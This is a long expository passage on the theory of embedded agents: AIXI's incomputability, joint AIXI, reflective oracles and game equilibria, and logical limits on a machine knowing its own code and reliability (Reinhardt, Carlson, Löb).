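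Part of Ismael's solution is that determinism does not guarantee that anything inside the universe could have the knowledge Laplace imagined. Only the total state of the universe fixes the future, and a predictor inside the universe can never establish that it knows the total state. However many facts it collects, another object could be on its way to interfere with the box. Relativity tightens this limit, because influences that reach the box as it flashes may not have had time to reach the predictor beforehand.

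But missing information can't be the whole explanation. A sturdy box would flash the same colour despite small disturbances, so a predictor might know enough about its surroundings without knowing everything. It might also guess the total state correctly. Either way, the box would still falsify the prediction.

The other part of Ismael's solution covers these cases. The past affects the flash only through the prediction, so the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction, then revise it in light of the result, and so on. Only the predictor whose own answer is the box's input faces this difficulty, and someone else can easily predict the flash once the box has received that input. This is also the part that applies to *D*, which has its complete text and needs no further information about the universe.

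### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's incomputability stems from the same diagonal argument. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence of bits, giving an exact fraction as the probability of each next bit. Consider the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the program gives the lower probability, or 0 in a tie. We can generate this sequence by running the program, so it is computable. But the program never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff's predictor learns them all, so it is incomputable.

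Some incomputable things are harder to compute than others. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places AIXI on a scale called the arithmetical hierarchy. Computable questions are at the bottom. Above them are limit-computable questions, for which a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem is an example. A program can simulate another program, output "runs forever" at first, and change its output to "stops" if the other program ever stops. Beyond this level, even endless revision does not work, and the machine needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can decide.

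The environments that AIXI considers are near the bottom of this scale. For each one, a program can approximate the probabilities with estimates that rise toward the true values. AIXI itself is higher up. Leike and Hutter prove that its original form, with an infinite future, is not even limit computable. They consider this a serious defect because they think a theoretical ideal should be one that a real machine could at least approach.

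AIXI's next action is hard to compute for two reasons. The first is that actions can be tied. If two actions seem to be worth 0.5 each, a more precise calculation might show that one is worth slightly more, but no finite calculation can confirm that they are exactly equal. AIXI can break a tie arbitrarily, but it would have to know that there was one. The second reason is that the original definition of value counts only futures in which the interaction never ends, and it is harder to determine whether a program will produce output forever than whether it will stop.

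Leike and Hutter fix both problems. They define value step by step instead, which avoids the condition about lasting forever, and they let the agent choose any action whose value is within a small margin, ε, of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable.

Even this agent, though closer to computable than AIXI, is not in its own hypothesis class. If a program can approximate the probabilities of a deterministic policy from below, it can also compute the policy by waiting until the estimate for one action passes one half. But Leike and Hutter show that, for some choices of universal machine, finding a nearly optimal action is as hard as the halting problem.

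Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environments. Wyeth and Hutter say this difference arises because AIXI calculates the best action according to its beliefs, rather than drawing an action at random from them. If the world contains AIXI, or another agent like it, no hypothesis in AIXI's class describes that world exactly, so AIXI has no grain of truth. Some of its computable hypotheses may still imitate that world well for a while, but the usual theorem does not guarantee that its predictions will converge.

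### Joint AIXI: predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI's hypotheses treat its actions as inputs from outside, so they don't assign probabilities to those actions. An obvious change is to have the agent predict the whole history, including its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Researchers generally assumed it would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no solid proof of this, so they investigated it in 2025.

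Joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior over complete histories, in which actions and percepts alternate. Write $\xi_U(x)$ for the probability that this prior gives to a history beginning with *x*. For a past history *h* and a possible action *a*, the agent's probability for the next percept *e* is

$$\xi_U(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\xi_U(h,a,e)}{\xi_U(h,a)}$$

Joint AIXI plans for the highest expected reward, as AIXI does, but its predictions come from a prior that also gives a probability for its own next action. Joint AIXI therefore has a self-model, though it doesn't use that probability to choose its action.

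With this change, a hypothesis in joint AIXI gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, even before the next percept arrives. Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about the two-button box. Under the first, the agent presses left with probability 3/4 and both buttons give a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses left with probability 1/4 and neither button gives a reward. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so it expects a reward of 3/4. When it considers pressing right, the weight falls to 1/4, and so does the expected reward. It therefore presses left, although the choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. AIXI would expect a reward of 1/2 from each button.

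Wyeth and Hutter compare this to evidential decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an action partly by what the action would indicate about the world. They also note that joint AIXI is somewhat short-sighted because it ignores its intended later actions when predicting the next percept.

### Failing to learn that the box copies the button

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictor in about the simplest environment possible. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward, so if the actions begin 0, 1, 1, the history begins 00 11 11. After a few rounds, a person would be certain that the second bit of each pair copies the first.

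The joint predictor can fail to become certain, however much data it receives. Wyeth and Hutter take this result from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studied whether Solomonoff's predictor could learn a simple pattern in some positions of a sequence when the other positions followed no pattern. The question also matters for ordinary learning, because a rule might connect images of letters with their labels even if no simple rule generates the images.

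The failure occurs because Solomonoff's prior gives some probability to the sequence ending. Some programs print a few bits and then stop, or run forever without printing anything else, so the prior's probabilities of 0 and 1 for the next bit add up to less than one.

Lattimore and colleagues show how to exploit this. They pick a number *n* and build a string one bit at a time, while running ever better approximations of the prior. Whenever the weight of one of the two possible continuations rises above $2^{-n}$, they add the other bit. Every addition discards at least $2^{-n}$ of the total weight, so the process must eventually stop adding bits. The two continuations then have a combined weight of at most $2^{1-n}$. But the string has far more weight, because a short program can produce it from *n* alone. For *n* = 100, the continuations together have a weight of at most $2^{-99}$, while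 the string has about $2^{-13}$, up to a constant factor. Almost all of the string's weight therefore belongs to programs that print nothing further, so the predictor assigns a probability close to 1 to the sequence ending there.

Joining such strings together, with *n* rising fast enough, gives an infinite sequence that keeps returning the predictor to this state. Writing every bit twice turns the sequence into a history of the copying environment. The predictor then repeatedly receives the first bit of a pair and assigns a fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending there, when it should predict a copy of that bit.

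Since this happens infinitely often, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of correct percepts shrinks to zero. If its probability for the copied bit dropped to 0.9 on a hundred occasions, those alone would reduce the total to less than 0.00003. AIXI's own mixture avoids this problem because it includes the copying environment as a hypothesis. That hypothesis predicts every percept with certainty, so the mixture's probability for the series never falls below the hypothesis's prior weight.

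Joint AIXI's predictor doesn't dominate AIXI's. One predictor dominates another if the probability it assigns to every history is at least some fixed fraction of the other's. The fraction can be tiny, but it must be the same for histories of any length. The usual proof that a Bayesian predictor learns quickly relies on domination, so that proof doesn't apply to joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's predictor doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either.

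They also describe a different mixture that restores domination. It still contains hypotheses about complete histories, but updates their weights only by how well they predicted the percepts. This suggests that the problem comes from treating the agent's actions as evidence for or against a hypothesis.

### What normalisation repairs

A simpler fix is to rule out the possibility that the sequence ends. Solomonoff's normalisation does this by dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum, so they add up to one. Suppose the predictor gives 0.1 to the copied bit, 0.001 to the other bit and 0.899 to the sequence ending. After normalisation, the copied bit has a probability of about 0.99.

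Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor eventually learns any computable pattern of this kind, even if the rest of the sequence is chaotic. They show that the programs that first get a bit of the pattern wrong at a particular position have about as much total weight as the programs that print the sequence up to that position and stop. The weight of the erring programs becomes negligible compared with that of all the programs that have predicted the sequence correctly so far.

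This result also implies that the original predictor must eventually give the copied bit more probability than the other bit, because normalisation doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. The original predictor fails because it keeps assigning probability to the sequence ending.

Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to every deterministic environment in AIXI's class. If the interaction never ends, the probability that the normalised joint predictor assigns to the correct percept approaches one, whatever actions the agent takes. The theorem does not establish how quickly the predictor learns, and it does not cover environments that involve chance. It therefore applies to the original two-button box but not to the noisy one that gives a reward three times in four. Whether the result extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

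### Joint AIXI's own actions

Both the failure and the repair concern a worst case in which an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter make this assumption because joint AIXI, like AIXI, picks the action it believes is best instead of sampling one from its beliefs. The process that generates its history therefore lies outside its hypothesis class, and they could not find a useful guarantee about its actions.

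The harmful sequence of actions must be incomputable, because Solomonoff's predictor would learn any computable one. Joint AIXI's policy might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter's theorem does not show that joint AIXI fails. They do not know whether the agent would behave well in reasonable environments if it chose its own actions.

The positive theorem also does not show that joint AIXI can predict itself. It covers the percepts and places no restriction on the actions, so joint AIXI's predictions of its own actions could stay wrong forever even as its predictions of the box became almost perfect. If a computable policy chose the actions in a computable environment, the complete history would be in the hypothesis class, and the predictor would learn the actions too. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee about its own policy. Researchers at MIRI, who presumed that it would fail,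 enlarged the hypothesis class by adding reflective oracles, which may answer at random in borderline cases, so that the agent's own policy could belong to the class.

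## Do random answers remove the contradiction?

The agent *D*, which does the opposite of its forecast, has no correct forecast because *f* = 1 − *f* has no solution when *f* must be 0 or 1. If *f* can be any probability, the solution is one half. A forecast that *D* will press left with probability one half would be correct if *D* pressed each button half the time. The hard part is making this work for every machine at once, including machines that consult forecasts about one another.

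A stronger forecaster of the usual kind doesn't help. An oracle that solves the halting problem can predict any ordinary program, but it can't in general predict programs that consult the same oracle. Predicting those takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same obstacle for universal prediction. Whatever deterministic oracle the hypotheses use, no program using that oracle can compute the best predictor for them. A reflective oracle avoids this endless hierarchy because, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, it "serves as its own oracle machine".

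### Three cases

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced the device. Their machines are Turing machines that can flip coins and send queries to the oracle. A query consists of a machine *M* and a threshold *p*, which is a fraction between 0 and 1, and it asks whether *M* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. *M* may consult the oracle too, so its output can depend on the oracle's answers as well as on coin flips. If *M* always stops with an output of 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must answer as follows:

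| Probability that *M* outputs 1 | The oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above *p* | Always 1 |
| Below *p* | Always 0 |
| Exactly *p* | 0 or 1, and possibly random |

Each random answer is independent of the others, so a machine that sends the same borderline query twice may get two different answers.

Some machines may never stop. Suppose *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle then treats *M* as if it output 1 with some fixed probability *q* between 0.3 and 0.5, and applies the same three rules to *q*. In effect, it divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Missing probability of this kind kept joint AIXI's predictor from learning that the box copies the button.

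### The liar machine

Let *L* be a machine that asks the oracle whether *L* outputs 1 with probability above one half, and outputs the opposite of the answer. *L* can obtain its own text for the query by Kleene's theorem. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1. *L* outputs 1 exactly when the answer is 0, which happens with probability 1 − *x*.

If 1 − *x* were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and *L* would never output 1. If 1 − *x* were below one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and *L* would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − *x* must be exactly one half. The query is then borderline, and the oracle may answer at random. If it answers 1 half the time, *L* outputs 1 half the time, as required. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective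 oracle must answer this query with the equivalent of a fair coin flip.

Other machines require a biased coin. If a machine queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.7 and then does the opposite, the same reasoning shows that this probability must be exactly 0.7, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.3.

A machine can also use the oracle to find its own output probability. Wyeth and colleagues describe a binary search in which the machine asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half, then whether it is above the midpoint of the remaining range, and so on. Ten queries narrow the range to a width of 1/1024. The machine needs only its own text and doesn't simulate itself, so it avoids the endless regress of an agent that forecasts by running a copy of itself.

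When *L* is the machine in question, the search's first answer is random. If it is 1, the remaining range is one half to 1, every later answer is 0, and the range shrinks towards one half from above. If it is 0, the range shrinks towards one half from below. The search can get arbitrarily close to one half but never confirms that the probability equals it. If it could confirm this, someone could build a machine that always outputs 1 when its probability is exactly one half and otherwise behaves like *L*. No probability would be consistent for that machine.

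### Why such an oracle exists

The liar machine also illustrates the existence proof. Suppose the oracle's rules correct a proposed value of *x*. If *x* is below one half, *L* outputs 1 more than half the time, so the corrected value is 1. If *x* is above one half, the corrected value is 0. If *x* is exactly one half, the rules allow any value. A graph of the corrected value against the proposed one stays at 1 until one half, drops vertically to 0 and stays there. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the proposed and corrected values are equal. Without the borderline case, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal.

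Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a crossing of this kind in many dimensions. It requires that at least one correction is always allowed, that any average of two allowed corrections is also allowed, and that the graph includes its own edges. Fallenstein and colleagues apply an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem to a list containing the oracle's answer probability for every query and the output probability for every machine. Each machine's output probability must match what the machine does in a single step. For example, if the step is a coin flip, the probability must be the average of the probabilities for the two states that could follow. A list that needs no correction describes a reflective oracle.

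This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that lists all queries and works through them in stages. At stage *k*, it gives each of the first *k* queries a trial probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$, runs the machines for *k* steps and rejects the trial if it already breaks the rules. At stage 3, for instance, each of three queries has nine possible values, so there are 729 trials. The procedure extends a surviving trial to the next stage and backtracks if no extension works. Each stage has finitely many trials, and the existence of a reflective oracle guarantees that some sequence of trials can be extended forever, so the choice at every stage eventually stops changing. The resulting oracle is therefore limit computable, though not computable.

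This oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could calculate the oracle's answer probability for a query about that machine, and then do the opposite without any randomness. The oracle's rules would then be inconsistent. Leike and colleagues explain that the random answers hide just enough information to prevent this.

### AIXI inside its own hypothesis class

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses these oracles to redefine AIXI, which in its original form can't accurately model a game against another AIXI. The new agent's hypothesis class contains every environment that a coin-flipping machine with access to the oracle can generate. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that such machines can compute both the agent's predictions and its policy.

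The agent predicts with a Bayesian mixture, as AIXI does. Bayes' rule divides by the probability the mixture gave to the percepts so far, so the machine that computes the mixture needs its own earlier predictions. It gets them by querying the oracle about itself on the shorter history. The completed mixture is one of the hypotheses, and it dominates the others.

When it chooses an action, the reflective version doesn't need to detect ties, which were an obstacle for the original AIXI. Suppose the values of pressing left and right are $V_L$ and $V_R$, both between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

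$$\frac{V_L-V_R+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent presses left. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may give either answer, but either button is then a best choice.

A machine with the oracle can therefore carry out the agent's policy, and an environment that contains such an agent is in the hypothesis class. With the limit-computable oracle, the policy is limit computable too, and it maximises expected reward exactly. For the original hypothesis class, Leike and Hutter had to accept any action within a small margin of the best.

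The diagonal argument against computable predictors used a sequence that always contains the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. A machine with the oracle can apply the same construction to the reflective mixture by querying whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above one half, then outputting 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. But this machine is one of the mixture's own hypotheses, with a prior weight of, say, $2^{-100}$. Whenever the mixture gives one bit a higher probability, the machine outputs the other, and the probability the mixture assigns to the whole sequence falls by more than a factor of two relative to the probability this hypothesis assigns. Domination limits the total relative fall to a factor of $2^{100}$, so on average this can happen at most 100 times. At every other step, the mixture must give each bit a probability of exactly one half, and the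 oracle's random answer determines the output.

The predictor also learns better because it belongs to its own class. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns any computable rule that governs some of the bits in a sequence, even if no program could generate the rest. This holds even when the rule involves chance, while it is still unknown whether Solomonoff's normalised predictor can learn such rules. A reflective predictor would therefore learn that the good button on the noisy two-button box gives a reward three times in four, whatever the sequence of presses, provided it sees that button pressed enough times.

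Kusum's proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis is in the class only because the predictor is. The predictor can't predict much worse than this hypothesis, and the two differ only where the rule applies, so the predictor has to learn the rule. The proof shows that the expected total squared error is at most proportional to the length of the rule's description.

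### Agents that predict each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read and predict each other. Then no pair of choices is consistent, because if the first is going to show heads, the second will show tails, so the first should show tails as well, and so on.

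A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that if each player uses a reflective oracle to pick a best response to the others, their strategies always form a Nash equilibrium. The players' randomness comes from the oracle's borderline answers. Each player treats the other as part of the environment, so neither needs a special category for opponents.

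That theorem assumes that the players know each other's programs. Learning about each other from experience is harder. Leike and colleagues show that a grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn what game they are in. In their example of repeated matching pennies, the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win them all by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But each player starts with a strong belief that departing from its routine will bring a reward of zero forever, so neither experiments. Both can predict the rewards from their routines almost perfectly. They do badly because they don't explore, and modelling each other better wouldn't fix that.

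The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This leads the agent to try actions it would otherwise avoid. Leike and colleagues proved that players who all use this method in any computable game approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. For any margin ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best possible expected reward approaches one. The result covers only situations that arise during play, because the players may never learn how the others would act in other situations.

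In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues returned to the setting of Kalai and Lehrer, in which the same game is repeated and each player knows its own payoffs. The 2016 paper claimed that reflective oracles solve this case too, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote it, say that it neither stated the problem quite correctly nor proved the solution. They construct a class of strategies and a prior over it, and players who maximise expected reward under this prior eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need extra exploration or the knowledge that their opponents are Bayesian.

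Wyeth and colleagues also extend the oracle from two outputs to any finite number and let players have different sets of actions. They apply the result to Self-AIXI, which predicts its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues have since developed a variant of the oracle called a reflective universal inductor. The post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth Problem*, which announced the 2025 paper, describes most of that paper as filling in definitions and algorithms that the 2016 paper left implicit.

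Earlier theorems had suggested that no such solution was possible. John Nachbar showed that certain conditions on a class of strategies can't all hold at once. One of them requires every random strategy to have a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the random strategy has a noticeable probability of taking. The reflective class fails this condition because it contains another diagonal strategy, which on turn *t* asks the oracle about the *t*-th machine on a list of all machines and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that the diagonal strategy would never take.

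Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a more worrying problem in 2001. A rational player of matching pennies randomises only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. If someone adds a small random amount to each payoff, the chance of an exact tie is zero. The players then stop randomising and either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it excludes arbitrary real-number payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. With this reply, the theorem still holds, but the players' behaviour depends on exact ties, which noise in a physical machine would disturb.

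### What the agent still doesn't know

An agent with a reflective oracle can find the probability of each of its actions, after any history and to any precision. If one action is clearly best, its probability is 1, so the agent can know what it will do. In a tie, the agent can know, for example, that it will press left with probability one half, but not which button it will press this time. Querying the oracle early doesn't help, because the answer may be different when the agent asks again to act. If the oracle revealed the actual outcome in advance, an agent could read it and do the opposite, and *D*'s contradiction would return.

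The agent also has no reason to prefer one reflective oracle to another. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the answer. The oracle is consistent if it always answers 1, always answers 0 or flips a fair coin. Similarly, two agents rewarded only for pressing the same button are in equilibrium when both press left, both press right, or both choose at random with equal probability. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The agents can learn from their oracle which equilibrium they are in, but their code and rewards don't explain why they are in that one.

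Agents can rely on each other's probabilities in this way only if they share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players. They think it makes sense for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment. They also speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind.

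### Unlimited computing power

One objection is that no real agent could have a reflective oracle. Even the limit-computable one would take too much computation in practice. By stage 10, the search has more than $10^{30}$ possible trials, which cover only ten queries. An agent that stopped the search early could not know whether its answers were right.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano accept that real agents have limited resources, but point out that statisticians and economists also use perfect reasoners as a first approximation. Studying a perfect reasoner that is part of its environment could help separate the problems caused by limited computation from those caused by being embedded in the world. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) also sets aside limits on computation.

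A better reply is that limiting computation doesn't remove the original problem. *Attacking the grain of truth problem*, an Alignment Forum post, observes that if we restrict an agent's hypotheses to environments below some level of complexity, the agent itself will always be above that level. For example, if an agent's hypotheses are all the short programs that finish within 1,000 steps, it needs far more than 1,000 steps to run them all. Two equally powerful agents of this kind are still missing from each other's hypotheses, just as two copies of AIXI are.

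The oracle's answers can be computed in some small cases. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano consider a finite list of queries about machines that consult the oracle only on queries from the same list, and only a limited number of times. They turn this list into a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. The liar machine's single query becomes a game with three players, and a list of 100 queries, with up to ten oracle calls per machine, becomes a game with 2,100 players. A group of real agents could therefore have consistent forecasts of one another if they fixed their questions in advance, but a universal agent can't limit its questions this way.

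## What must a machine give up to know its own code?

With a reflective oracle, an agent can have accurate probabilities for its own actions. An agent that reasons by proof may also want to know for certain that it runs a particular program, or that its conclusions are always true. Logicians have shown that it can know either of these but not both.

### A machine as a list of sentences

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2018) treats a machine's knowledge as the list it would print if we asked for everything it knows about arithmetic and about its own knowledge. The machine prints "1 + 1 = 2", then "I know that 1 + 1 = 2", and so on without end. The letter *K* stands for "I know", so *K*(φ) is true when the sentence φ appears on the list. $W_e$ is the set of sentences that program number *e* prints.

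A machine is factive if every sentence on its list is true, so that *K*(φ) implies φ. A machine that prints nothing is trivially factive, but one that prints every sentence is not, because it prints "0 = 1". A machine that prints exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is factive, but it doesn't print every sentence of the form "*K*(φ) implies φ".

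Alexander's machines know the axioms of arithmetic and all tautologies, and whenever they know both φ and "φ implies ψ", they know ψ. They also know that they have these abilities. The question is whether such a machine can have two further kinds of self-knowledge:

- **Knowledge of factivity:** for every φ, the machine knows that *K*(φ) implies φ.
- **Knowledge of its code:** for some number *e* and every φ, the machine knows that *K*(φ) is true exactly when φ is in $W_e$.

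### Reinhardt's contradiction

The logician William Reinhardt showed in the mid-1980s that no factive machine of this kind can know both its own code and that it is factive. Alexander's shorter version of the proof uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what Kleene's recursion theorem does for programs. The lemma gives a sentence λ that is true exactly when program *e* never prints λ. Suppose the machine knows that its code is *e* and that it is factive.

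1. λ is true exactly when λ is not in $W_e$. The machine knows this because it is a theorem of arithmetic.
2. *K*(λ) is true exactly when λ is in $W_e$. The machine knows this because it knows its code.
3. From lines 1 and 2, *K*(λ) is true exactly when λ is false.
4. *K*(λ) implies λ. The machine knows this because it knows it is factive.
5. Suppose λ is false. Then *K*(λ) is true by line 3, so λ is true by line 4. The supposition contradicts itself, so λ is true.
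6. The machine knows lines 1, 2 and 4 and can follow the logic, so it knows λ. Therefore *K*(λ) is true.
7. By line 3, λ is false, which contradicts line 5.

Only line 6 requires the machine to know that it is factive, not just to be factive. If the machine is factive but doesn't know it, the machine lacks a premise it needs to prove λ. Even then, λ is true, and an outsider who knows that the machine is factive can prove it.

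A programmer can still put both kinds of statement on a machine's list. That machine prints λ. One can then confirm by arithmetic that program *e* prints λ, so the machine also prints "λ is false". From this contradiction it derives every sentence, including "0 = 1".

Reinhardt's own formulation, known as Reinhardt's schema, concerns formulas φ about a number *x*:

$$\exists e\,K\,\forall x\,(K\phi\leftrightarrow x\in W_e)$$

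For example, φ might be "the *x*th Turing machine runs forever". The schema then means that there is a program that the machine knows lists exactly the numbers *x* for which it knows φ. Alexander (2018) explains in *A machine that knows its own code* that a machine that knew its whole code could work out such a program for every φ. Reinhardt found one instance of the schema that contradicts the usual axioms of knowledge.

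The result that a machine cannot know its own code assumes that the machine knows its own factivity. Logicians often left this assumption out when they summarised the result. It comes from a closure rule in the usual axioms, under which the machine knows every axiom that describes it, including factivity. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) removes factivity from the closure rule. Factivity then remains true of the machine, but the machine does not know it, and the contradiction disappears.

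### Knowing that one is some machine

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know it was truthful and also know that it was a machine, as long as it didn't know which one. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. The difference lies in the order of two symbols, as Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows by separating three claims about an ideal knower that knows it is truthful:

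| Claim | In symbols | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine lists exactly what the knower knows | $\exists e\,(K=W_e)$ | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The knower knows that some machine does | $K\,\exists e\,(K=W_e)$ | Consistent (Carlson) |
| The knower knows of a particular machine that it does | $\exists e\,K\,(K=W_e)$ | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

Koellner examines an old argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorems prove the human mind is not a machine. The argument fails because it refutes only the third claim in the table, and a mind could be a machine without knowing which machine it is. Gödel had recognized this himself, telling the logician Hao Wang that if some computer were equivalent to mathematical intuition, we would either not know its exact specification or not know that it worked correctly.

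Carlson's proof has to avoid circular reasoning. A machine's statement "what I know is true" is one of the things it knows, so checking that statement seems to require first checking all its knowledge, including the statement itself. Carlson's method attaches a level to each use of *K*. A sentence known at one level may refer only to knowledge at lower levels, so the sentences can be checked in order. The levels are ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. A theorem about ordinals then shows that certain levels are so alike that any proof using higher levels has a copy using only lower ones. Those levels therefore contain the same knowledge, and Carlson can remove the levels from *K*. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) extends the method to many machines.

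Carlson's machine could read its entire program, print it, run it and prove theorems about what it does. But it could never establish that this program's list was its own list, because the sentence λ for that program would then produce the contradiction.

### Knowing which machine one is

Alexander proved the other half by building a machine that knows its exact code. For each number *e*, he defined a set of axioms, *A*(*e*), containing the axioms of arithmetic, the basic rules of knowledge except factivity, and, for each φ, the statement that *K*(φ) is true exactly when φ is in $W_e$. The set also contains *K*(ψ) for every axiom ψ in it.

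For each *e*, let *f*(*e*) be the number of a program that lists everything that follows from the axioms *A*(*e*). For an arbitrary *e*, programs *f*(*e*) and *e* may not print the same list, and then the axioms about $W_e$ describe the wrong machine. But Kleene's theorem guarantees an *e* for which they do. Program *e* then prints exactly the consequences of axioms that identify it as program *e*.

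The machine is also factive. If *K*(φ) means that φ follows from *A*(*e*), then the axioms about $W_e$ are true because of how Alexander chose *e*, and he checks the others one by one. Since the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true. Alexander can make this argument because he is reasoning from outside the machine. If he added factivity to *A*(*e*), he would have to check that axiom too. It is true only if all the consequences of *A*(*e*) are true, which is what he was trying to prove.

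In both halves, the machine represents its self-knowledge as infinitely many separate statements, one for each φ, and has no single sentence meaning "everything I know is true".

A machine can know both the code of a lower-ranked machine and that the machine is truthful, though it can't know both about itself. *Self-referential theories* describes infinite families of machines arranged in ranks, with no infinite descent. In one family, every machine knows the exact code of every machine, including itself, and knows that all the machines ranked below it are truthful. In another, each machine knows that it is truthful and knows the codes only of the machines below it.

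### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, proved in 1955, explains why a machine must give up so much to know that it is reliable. Let *T* be a formal system that includes arithmetic. If *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". If *T* proves ψ, then it also proves "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". Since *T* can verify its own proof of ψ, it proves φ. *T* can formalize this argument, so it proves "if *T* proves ψ, then *T* proves φ". Now assume that *T* also proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Combining the two, *T* proves "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". This is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ and, by the first argument, φ.

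Suppose an agent reasons in *T* about a box with two buttons and knows that exactly one of them pays. It adopts the principle that if it can prove "left pays", then left pays, and likewise for right. By Löb's theorem, it can now prove both that left pays and that right pays, without pressing either button. Its beliefs are now inconsistent, even though the principle seemed to express only modest confidence in its own proofs. The agent can safely adopt this principle only for sentences it can already prove, where the principle adds nothing.

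Löb's theorem also explains Reinhardt's contradiction. Carlson's machine knows that *K*(φ) implies φ, but it can't translate *K* into a statement about a particular program. If it learned its code, it could replace *K*(φ) with "program *e* prints φ", and by the theorem it would then have to accept every φ. Alexander's machine can make the translation, so it can't even know that it will never print "0 = 1".

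This kind of loss can occur without exact knowledge of the code. Koellner reports another theorem of Reinhardt's about an ideal knower that knows it is truthful. If such a knower knows, sentence by sentence, that some formal system contains everything it knows, it doesn't know that the system is consistent.

A machine that can't prove its own axioms are consistent could add their consistency as a new axiom. Brauer, in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, argues that anyone who believes a mathematical theory is already committed to its consistency, even though the theory doesn't entail it. But adding the axiom gives the machine a new set of axioms, whose consistency it can't prove either. Koellner describes the same process in arithmetic as a series of stronger systems, each of which proves the consistency of the one before it, so each addition lets the machine trust its previous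 set of axioms.

### Almost knowing one's own probabilities

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole". A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences. Their reflection principle holds for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

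$$a<P(\phi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\phi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

The first *P* is the actual assignment of probabilities, and the *P* inside the brackets is the symbol for it in the language. If the probability of φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the reasoner is certain that it does.

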